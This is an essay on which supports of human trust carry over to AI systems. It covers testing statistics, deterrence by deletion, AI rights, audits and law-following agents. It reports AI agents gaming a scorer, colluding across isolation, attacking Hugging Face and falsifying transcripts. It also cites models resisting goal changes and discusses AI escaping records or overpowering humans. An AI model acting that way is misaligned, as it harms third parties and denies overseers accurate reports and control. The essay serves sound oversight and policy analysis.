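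For the same reason, copies add evidence only if they meet different situations. If 1,000 copies each handle the same 300 cases and give the same answers, the company has 300,000 clean results but has tested only 300 cases. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, as it was for the surgeon, not the 0.001% that 300,000 separate cases would support. Copies that choose their answers partly at random add a little more evidence, because repeating a case can reveal a mistake that a model makes only occasionally.

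A company that uses several different systems to check one another cannot safely assume that they will fail independently. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if they had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

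A long record without joint failures doesn't show that two systems fail independently, either. Suppose each system fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they share a weakness, joint failures might happen once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Testers who ran the pair for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of never seeing one.

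Observing more copies of a model does not help detect one that behaves well until the stakes are high. If the model has such a threshold, every copy has the same one, so a million copies that pay small invoices correctly are no better evidence than one copy that does.

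## Which supports of trust carry over to AI systems

A hospital trusts its surgeon partly because she could lose her licence and her record follows her from job to job. It also trusts her because her colleagues would probably object if she did something dreadful, she wants much the same things as other people, and she can do only so much on her own. AI systems lack some of these supports, though developers or legislators could supply a few.

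### A penalty the agent minds

A treasurer who steals can lose her money, her freedom and her career. An AI system has none of these, but its developer can delete or retrain it. That would matter to a system that plans ahead for some goal, because it could not pursue the goal once deleted.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the threat of deletion for misconduct adds almost no deterrence. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property, and a company has a strong incentive to replace a system whose goals differ from its own. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, a replacement with an overlap of 80% is worth much more to the owner. A system with the wrong goals can therefore expect deletion or retraining however well it behaves. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being replaced this year even if it behaves well, and misconduct carries a further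 20% chance of detection and deletion. Misconduct then lowers its chance of lasting the year only from 10% to 8%.

A developer could make the threat effective by promising to keep well-behaved systems running. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such a promise could be credible, because humans would gain by breaking it as AI systems improved. Threats also have no effect on a system that does not care about its own future. It is unclear how much current models care about theirs, though Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals.

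### An identity that lasts

A hospital can learn from a surgeon's record how she has worked, and the record also gives her something to lose. An AI system's record can provide the same kind of evidence without giving the system anything to lose.

A track record can be more precise evidence about a model than about a person. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can check that the file is identical to the one that produced the record, whereas a surgeon may have changed since last year without anybody noticing. But a running copy of the model often stops for good when it finishes its task, so, like a fishmonger making his last delivery to a restaurant, it has little to lose by damaging its record.

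An AI system could also escape a bad record by copying itself. If it owed damages, it could leave the debt with one copy and carry on as another, much as a dishonest builder closes one company and opens the next. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems can replicate as easily as people copy and paste, and would not give these systems a right to replicate. They also suggest requiring AI systems to log what they use computing power for and to share copies of their parameters, both of which would make a record harder to escape.

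### Independence and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

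Many of these agents had received an impossible task by mistake. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

Once the attack picked up, over 90% of the 533 agents the investigators counted on the message board quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that declined to take part after working out that another agent's activity was malicious.

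These agents would have made poor second signatories, because one checking another's work during the attack would probably have joined in. Large human conspiracies are fragile because any member may talk. If each of 700 conspirators independently has a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them does is below 0.1%. But if they all share a disposition to keep quiet, adding more conspirators doesn't make exposure more likely.

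The 58% figure (700 out of 1,200) is not the probability that a copy of a model will misbehave. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board, and those that found it were often already looking for a way to cheat. Not all of the other 500 refused, since most were apparently not on the board at the time.

It is also unclear how much copying contributed. The agents did not all run on the same model, so they were not all copies of one another. They were in constant contact, and some led others. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Groups of people can behave like this too. To measure the effect of identical parameters alone, researchers would have to put copies in the same situation without letting them communicate, then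 repeat the experiment with a mixture of models.

The incident also suggests that penalties don't always deter AI agents. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks but could help the other agents. Those recruiting others looked for agents with little budget left and therefore little to lose. The threat of a failing score would probably not have deterred an agent in that position.

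### Familiar motives and human limits

Knowledge of human motives helps a patient trust an unfamiliar surgeon, but it carries over only in part to AI systems. Language models learn from human writing, so their reasoning often looks familiar. One agent reacted to its discovery with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and the wish to help one's peers is easy to understand. But hardly any group of people who believed a test was impossible would break into a company to pass it instead of complaining to the examiner.

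Researchers could partly make up for this by learning which kinds of training produce which kinds of behaviour. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether specific training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A developer may release another model in that time, but findings about training methods could still apply to it.

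Institutions also rely on the fact that one person can't do much in a day. Suppose an auditor reviews a company's payments every evening. A dishonest clerk who enters a false payment of 1,000 euros every ten minutes will have stolen 48,000 euros in an eight-hour day. A program that enters one every second will have stolen 28.8 million euros in the same time. In the Hugging Face incident, less than three days passed between the first message on the board and an attack by hundreds of agents. Arvan's advice in Scientific American to police AI systems as we police people works only if people have time to intervene.

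Unlike the other supports, this one is easy for an owner to restore. If the company caps the program's payments at 48,000 euros a day, it can lose no more to the program than to the clerk. But the cap also removes most of the benefit of the program's speed, and a competitor may choose not to set one.

### What developers can do with a machine but not with a person

A developer can save an AI system's state and run it repeatedly from the same point. Suppose a system diverts a payment, and investigators want to know whether this was a fluke. They can restore the state just before the act and run it 1,000 times. If the system diverts the payment in 1% of runs, they can expect to see about ten cases. They can then change one detail, such as the sum of money or a message from another agent, and count again. Investigators can't run this test on a human treasurer who steals, because they can't return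 her to the moment before the theft with no memory of it.

This could show whether an agent would have done something even more severe in other circumstances, a question METR wants investigators to ask. With a person, the answer is speculation. But investigators must also restore the system's surroundings, which is hard if those included hundreds of other agents and another company's computers.

Investigators can also read much of what an AI system does before it makes a decision. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and the finding about the agents' motives comes from those transcripts. Someone investigating a bribery ring would have to rely on what its members admitted.

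The transcripts were not fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automatic scorer rather than humans. They didn't try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Future systems may be more careful if they learn that someone reads what they write.

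Developers can also restrict a machine by design. An employer can lock the archive in a vault, but a developer can build a system that has no means of making payments or sending messages. How well such a restriction protects people depends on how well engineers build it. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them got around the isolation.

Finally, developers can run tests that nobody would permit on people. A hospital may not test its surgeon by offering a bribe to kill a patient, but a developer can offer an AI system an imaginary bribe of any size, in 10,000 variations. Such tests would help to expose an agent that behaves well only until the stakes are high, provided it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Developers may not always have this freedom. Salib and Goldstein mention a growing number of scholars who think that AI systems may soon be able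 to suffer, and if those scholars are right, some of these tests would be cruel.

### Incentives for developers

Whether or not deterrence works on an AI system, it can work on the people who build it, because they don't want to lose money or their reputations. Legislators can apply it to developers much as they already do to carmakers and banks.

Liability after the fact is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth 100 billion euros could cause a catastrophe that costs a trillion, and a precaution costing 2 billion would reduce the chance of this by one percentage point. On average, the precaution would save society 10 billion euros but the company only 1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no reason to pay for it. Liability is also weak where AI agents work for the state. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following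 AI*, note that legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from lawsuits.

Audits can reduce the gap because they take place before anything goes wrong. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. To protect the public, auditors themselves need oversight, so that they don't simply please the companies that pay them. In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 would let approved private bodies certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state.

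Other commitments are voluntary. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that breaks a voluntary accord risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws, but no fine. Anthropic committed the same month to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

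The Hugging Face investigation is one example of such access. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI's staff answered their questions and collected data for them. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account, and earlier incidents were outside their remit. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One reader of the LessWrong version called the terms extremely restrictive. He wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators consider requiring companies to allow this after serious incidents.

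Salib and Goldstein think that rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. This is too pessimistic about the period before that happens. People still decide whether to train a system, what to connect it to and when to switch it off, and a fine can influence those decisions even if nobody supervises the system's individual acts. Their objection is fair if a system escapes its owner's control, because the owner then can't stop it, even to avoid a fine.

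### Law without shared values

The other route is to bring AI systems themselves under the law. The economist Robin Hanson defended it in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, against experts who thought it very important that future robots have the right values. He compares choosing robots with choosing a country to live in. Most people would look for a country where they could prosper and had little reason to fear for their lives or property, rather than consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. He concludes that we should want capable, law-abiding robots and needn't care much what else they want, as long as they get it mainly by trading. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers.

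Hanson expects shared law to protect humans even after robots become vastly more capable than people. Humans would then resemble pensioners in a foreign country, with few skills to sell but with property of their own. The robots would respect that property if they used the same law among themselves, because a robot that robbed a human would weaken a rule that also protected its own property.

That last step is doubtful, because legal systems have often protected one group's property while letting its members take another's, as colonial governments did. Powerful robots could likewise keep the laws that protect robots and drop those that protect humans. A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* raises a related objection, that such a law would need effective ways to prevent the concentration of power. He thinks this might be possible if many AI systems compete with one another. The Hugging Face agents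 are a reason to doubt this, since hundreds of them cooperated against the rules although nobody had asked them to.

### Rights that give AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein turn a similar idea into a detailed legal proposal. They begin with a game in which humans and a capable AI system with different goals can either attack or ignore each other. Attacking includes anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, such as humans shutting the system down. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

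| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

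Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights. An AI system might then trade a cancer cure to humans for computing power to use for its own goals. Each deal benefits both sides, and a long series of them may be worth more than defeating the other side, which would end all trade. The rights would also make penalties possible, because a system with money and contracts can lose them. A court could match a fine to the offence, which it can't do with deletion.

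In a three-round example in the appendix to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, each round of honest trade is worth 4 to each side, and a one-sided attack is worth 10. Three rounds of trade bring in 12, so trading is better. But this result depends on the assumption that an attack brings 10 in total, whenever it comes. If an attacker could keep what it had already earned, it would do best to trade twice and attack in the third round, for a total of 18. Salib and Goldstein could reply that a war would destroy those earnings, which is plausible for a war between equals but less so for a quick victory.

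Their account of the costs of war depends on power in the same way. If war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. If the AI has a 95% chance of winning and war destroys only 1%, it can expect about 94% from fighting, so it would accept peace only if humans settled for less than 6%.

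The main objection to giving AI systems rights is that a system could use them to acquire enough wealth and weapons that it no longer needs to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no incentive to cooperate. For less powerful systems, they would attach duties to the rights. For example, a system could not improve its own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons and political influence. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much it helped the system gain power, even if it had not yet caused harm.

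These duties require regulators to notice small violations by systems that may be smarter than they are. Regulators must also notice them early, since penalties lose their force once a system can win a conflict with few losses. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights such a system would have attacked at once, so rights at worst delay the conflict, though they admit that a later conflict could be more damaging. Their reply depends on the assumption that attacking is the best strategy from the start. They acknowledge that one could model the situation as a different game. If peace is already stable without rights, the added wealth is a risk with fewer benefits to offset it.

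### Obedience by design

Deterrence and trade are meant to give an AI system reasons to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead require developers to build agents that obey it even without those reasons, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would place duties on AI agents directly, and these duties would be about as broad as those it places on people. An agent would serve its employer loyally but refuse illegal orders.

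O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about agents without this restraint, which they call "AI henchmen". A government that wants to break the law currently needs officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Replacing them all with henchmen would remove this check. It could be an advantage here that copies of an AI system are the same, because a disposition to refuse would be present in every copy.

Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code, which works badly for vague terms such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues answer that current models can already read and reason about legal texts with some reliability, and that future agents could consult a lawyer in hard cases. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the central innovation is that an agent could have legal duties without becoming a legal person with full rights.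 Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires agents to have rights, because it relies on penalties and an agent without rights has nothing to forfeit.

Some critics think the proposal is unnecessary. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, a reader argues that an AI system that follows human preferences would obey every obviously good law anyway. The reply there is that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives. Law also has a practical advantage, because outsiders can often check whether an agent has broken a rule but can seldom tell whether it acted on the best interpretation of what people want.

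It is harder to find out whether an agent is disposed to obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that it is essential to verify this before entrusting agents with government power. No method can do so for all agents in the sense used in the computability proofs, but a ministry could give an agent 1,000 varied illegal orders in a simulation and count the refusals. If the agent refused them all, the 3/n bound would put its rate of obeying such orders below 0.3%, assuming that it treated the simulated orders like real ones. This would be more evidence than any ministry has about a civil servant on her first day.
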